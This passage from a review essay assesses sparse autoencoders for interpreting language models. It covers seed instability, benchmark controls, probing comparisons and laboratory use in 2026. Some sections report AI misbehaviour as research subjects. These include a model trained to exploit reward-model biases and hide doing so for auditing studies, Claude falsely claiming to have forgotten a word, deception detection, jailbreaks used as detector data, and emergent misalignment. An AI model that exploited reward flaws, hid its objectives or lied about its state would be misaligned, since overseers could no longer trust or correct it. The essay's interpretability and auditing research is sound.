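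Dictionaries from different seeds can also differ because training stopped too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracks SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for over 1,000 more passes, to about 2.4 times the level of random dictionaries. A researcher who stops training when the loss levels off may therefore have a dictionary that is still largely arbitrary.

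Some of the variation may also be harmless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that groups of unstable latents span the same subspaces across runs. If so, the model would determine the subspace, and the SAE's random initialization would determine how it is divided into latents. The instability would then matter little for research that treats such a group as a unit, but it would still be a problem for the usual practice of labelling and steering latents one by one.

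### Controls with random weights

Two SAEs trained on similar text could agree because their latents reflect the text more than the model. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Some of the latents fired on single tokens. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not interpret these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

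Others have found this control less reassuring. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) as one of the documented limitations of SAEs: they find features even in randomly initialised transformers. Some of this is to be expected, because a random transformer still receives real text and its activations still vary with the input tokens. But it does mean that an interpretable firing pattern is weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

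A latent's effects on the model's output are better evidence. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE training ignores these effects, so any match between them and the latent's description must come from the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested for such effects without using text to identify the latents. They multiplied each latent's dictionary direction by the matrix that the model uses to score output tokens, then checked whether the highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "ice". About a quarter of the latents passed, averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Removing a latent that passed usually changed its top token's score far more than removing a similar-sized latent that failed.

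The one-quarter figure depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. Latents that didn't meet them may still do something else, such as directing attention in the next layer. Even so, the result connects many latents to the model's own mechanisms, which an interpretability score does not.

### Known features and partly random SAEs

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the latents can't be compared with them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

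When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that sets the number of active latents per batch, found 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

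This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right features. The bias towards common features matches what Templeton and colleagues saw in Claude 3 Sonnet. The percentages probably do not apply to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder because their features are correlated, but the artificial activations also have unusually many active features, one for every five dimensions. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 7 to 29. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations.

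Matching latents to features by direction can overstate a sparse autoencoder's success. In a toy model with 22 known features, Bal found a matching direction for every feature, but two of the matched latents never fired when their feature was present. The matching ignored sign, and the model stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so one latent could count as a match for both features while responding to only one.

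For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A frozen encoder keeps the random directions that determine when latents fire, and learns only the thresholds and the dictionary. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 160 active latents. Probing is the accuracy of classifying text with the single best latent for a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

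| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline does well on every measure. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20, even though each comparison had only three training runs per SAE.

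The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training can change the direction of that component freely. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 allows a lot of learning. This freedom cannot fully explain the baselines' scores, because raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves a component of 0.31, lowered probing only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Both decoder baselines also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent fires, and the interpretability score measures only that. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

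The experiment undermines the metrics more than it undermines SAEs. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, a probe can find one that correlates with almost any concept. The editing score is an even worse metric, because it averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an SAE that changes nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline that explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. Researchers therefore cannot cite high scores on these tests as evidence that latents are the model's own units, as many had been doing.

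*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a perfect oracle as a control alongside SAEs with randomised weights. The oracle has the true directions and activations of artificial features, so a useful benchmark should clearly separate it from the randomised SAEs.

Averaging interpretability scores over randomly chosen latents also has a weakness: a few latents account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten latents that fire most often typically supply about 8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The latents that contribute most were systematically less interpretable than the rest, and more of them were near-duplicates of each other. These latents are also the most likely to appear when someone uses an SAE to explain a particular output, so the average score overstates how understandable the explanation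 is.

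## Whether SAEs beat simpler tools

An SAE could be useful even if its latents are not the units the model itself uses. Anthropic made the first serious case for preferring SAEs to linear probes.

Templeton and colleagues argued that a probe needs a labelled dataset for each concept, whereas one SAE training run produces millions of directions, and finding a relevant one usually takes only a few well-chosen prompts. A dictionary can also contain concepts that nobody thought to look for. When Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, the researchers checked which latents were active just before its answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, a concept they might never have thought to train a probe for. Raising that latent made Claude reveal the word.

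In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with probes built from the same few examples they had used to find each latent. Each probe was the model's activation on the positive examples minus its activation on the negative ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where the latent had worked. The SAE's advantage here is narrow, since it had already trained on an enormous number of activations and each probe had only a few examples. The researchers limited their claim to this setting and left open whether the advantage matters in practice.

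### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical advantage to using SAEs. They could not check an SAE against a model's true features, so they reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already help with some task unrelated to interpretability. They would have counted it as a good sign even if SAEs only came close to a strong baseline, as long as they did so in a clearly different way.

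They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They mainly wanted to know how well a detector works out of distribution, on prompts of a different kind from those in its training set. They expected SAEs to do better here. An ordinary "dense" probe can use every coordinate of the activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training data. A sparse probe should have less opportunity to do so because it uses only a few latents.

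The training set had 4,046 examples, including both harmful and ordinary requests. The researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training, to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocuous tasks.

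The dense probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

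The SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they were trained on the chat model's activations on web-style text, not conversations, and so might have lacked latents for concepts specific to chat. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better than fine-tuning.

The SAE also discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but did matter for unfamiliar ones, so restricting the probe to a few latents was not the only problem. A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested in distribution, but 0.048 lower out of distribution. Fine-tuning reduced the out-of-distribution gap to 0.039.

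Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and guessed that more than one was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would do badly. The model may contain the right concepts, but the SAE may have learned them poorly, perhaps through feature absorption, or missed some of them. A dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the signal. Better SAE training would help only if latents are poor or missing, and the explanation matters little to someone who needs a detector now.

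The dense probe was so good that an SAE could at best have matched it. The experiment is good evidence that SAEs are a poor choice for this task, but it cannot show how they would do on tasks where dense probes do poorly.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and keep SAEs as one tool among others. They said their own result would not have been enough to change course, but they also had parallel negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and Wu and colleagues, who built the AxBench benchmark, on steering. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Clear SAE wins over good baselines were rare and mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether text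 is a regular expression.

This overall pattern worried the team, because tasks where SAEs won should not have been so hard to find if SAEs were a large step forward. The researchers concluded that SAEs were unlikely to bring a major advance soon, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. But they did not call SAEs useless or tell others to stop working on them. They wanted future work to focus more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks and less on getting better reconstruction from fewer active latents.

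### Probing when labels are scarce or wrong

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested conditions in which a dense probe should struggle. They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page. They made the task harder by providing few training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, corrupting some labels, or testing on data that differed from the training data.

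They measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to an existing set of tools. For each dataset, they chose the best of five standard methods on validation data and measured its performance on test data. The methods ranged from logistic regression, which gives an ordinary linear probe, to small neural networks and decision trees. Then they added SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents to the options and repeated the procedure. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement in any of the four conditions. This result counts against the hope that a ready-made dictionary compensates for a lack of labels, at least for detection. The study did not repeat Anthropic's steering comparison.

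How well SAE probes performed depended heavily on the baseline. Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when the probes used each latent's highest value in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines used only the last token, while the SAE probes used the whole prompt. Against a baseline that could also combine information from all the tokens, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

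Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better but did not help significantly. Reconstruction quality therefore seems to be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is, at least for probing.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the agreement between this study and DeepMind's. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, so the studies are not fully independent. Kantamneni and colleagues also used the same model layer for every task. If a concept has a clean latent at some other layer, this choice hurts a sparse probe more than a dense one, which can combine many weak signals. The choice therefore favours dense probes, though correcting it is unlikely to reverse the result.

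### Finding what nobody has labelled

A more fundamental reply is that probing is the wrong test. A probe requires someone to name a concept and label examples of it. An SAE requires neither, which is its main attraction. Even a perfect SAE dictionary could lose to a probe on a concept that the model does not store as a single feature, and still be an excellent way to find out what the model does store.

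One finding from the DeepMind project favours SAEs. In an early version of the dataset, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that some harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by learning to detect questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, which means the dense probe got its near-perfect score on data that the SAE had helped to clean. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

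Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar errors in datasets. One latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar dataset had labelled as grammatical. Other latents showed that in a dataset for telling AI text from human text, the AI text more often ended with a full stop. But they could also find these problems by training an ordinary probe and reading the text that activated it most strongly. The SAE was quicker, because public websites already let people browse its latents, and it might do better where the accidental pattern is only the second or third strongest signal. These results show that SAEs are convenient, but not that they find things other methods cannot.

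Smith and colleagues also listed generating hypotheses about labelled text among the "signs of life" for SAEs. In this task, researchers use latents to suggest how two sets of documents differ. SAEs suit the task because researchers can then test the hypothesis on the documents, and the latent does not have to be one of the model's own units.

Auditing a model for a hidden objective is a more demanding test. In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. The version that Anthropic later used was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering the model has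 learned that its odd habits exploit these biases.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that AI agents in earlier work could pass this audit with an SAE trained on data that included the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained without them. This suggests that the SAE may have worked largely as a way to search for incriminating training data. Needing those documents in the training data is also a serious limitation, since an auditor doesn't usually know which ones to include.

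The new study trained its SAE only on generic text and gave it to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The SAE did not reliably improve the agent's success rate in any condition tested. It had latents for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The simplest tool, a search of the pretraining data, worked very well. Agents that could search only this data often typed "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately.

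Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could succeed without any access to the training data. An NLA uses prose instead of a dictionary. One language model describes an activation, another tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The NLA had some advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the audited model and so already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. NLAs also make things up, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false details usually fit the general theme of the text. Still, the result weakens the argument that SAEs are the natural choice for unsupervised discovery, since an NLA needs no labelled concepts either.

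In 2025, OpenAI also used SAE latents to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Researchers did not yet understand this effect, and Smith and colleagues remained most hopeful about SAEs for problems of this sort. But finding a latent linked to the behaviour does not show that a simpler method would have missed it.

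### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. Several successors are designed to describe the computation. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the output of a layer's block of neurons from the block's input, so its latents substitute for the neurons.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains why transcoders make it easier to trace a computation. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear. Suppose an earlier latent has a value of 2, and the direction it writes has a dot product of 0.3 with the direction a later latent reads. The earlier latent then adds 0.6 to the later one's input. With ordinary SAEs, the influence passes through the model's own neurons,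 where the effect of one latent depends on what else is active.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once, so a feature spread across layers can have a single latent instead of a near-copy in each. Cross-layer transcoders combine crosscoders with transcoders and predict the outputs of many MLP layers together. They take a lot of compute and memory because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

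Transcoders and crosscoders still rely on a sparse dictionary, so a better training target does not by itself remove the faults of SAEs. Smith and colleagues included both when they said that SAE-based techniques were unlikely to be a game-changer.

### Use at the laboratories in late 2026

Google DeepMind kept building these tools after its decision. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The release includes SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, as well as cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest model sizes. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that fundamental SAE research remained a low priority but expressed hope that the tools would be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues attributed the release to a surge of research using SAEs to study circuits.

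The new SAEs are also designed to address known faults. Matryoshka training is meant to reduce absorption, and every SAE for a base model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. DeepMind also added a penalty on latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, which are often hard to interpret. An L0 penalty does not single them out, because one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to that penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. Finally, DeepMind fine-tuned a few SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

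The team's research has moved away from the goal that motivated SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, the team described a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving specific safety problems directly. When SAEs for the newer Gemma 4 appeared in May 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring latents, credited them to another group, Decode Research.

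Anthropic uses SAEs in its safety work. According to its June *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important latents that were active. They can then use those latents to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the behaviour arose. The search is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice.

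One attempted remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In a test on a small open model, the assistant gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 (the answer is 88). The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had one for incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because averaging loses specific words.

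Anthropic's priorities have changed much as DeepMind's have. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Its newer tools include NLAs and the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version of the lens that needs only one linear map per layer.

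In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly, without SAEs. His main example is an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He found that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

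*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. It allows a neuron to have more than one meaning. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare "tornado" mode. This standard is weaker than monosemanticity, but it may be enough for following a computation, and using neurons avoids the reconstruction error of any learned dictionary. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, by contrast, a blind rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron of a one-layer model. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the models and the methods of description both differ.
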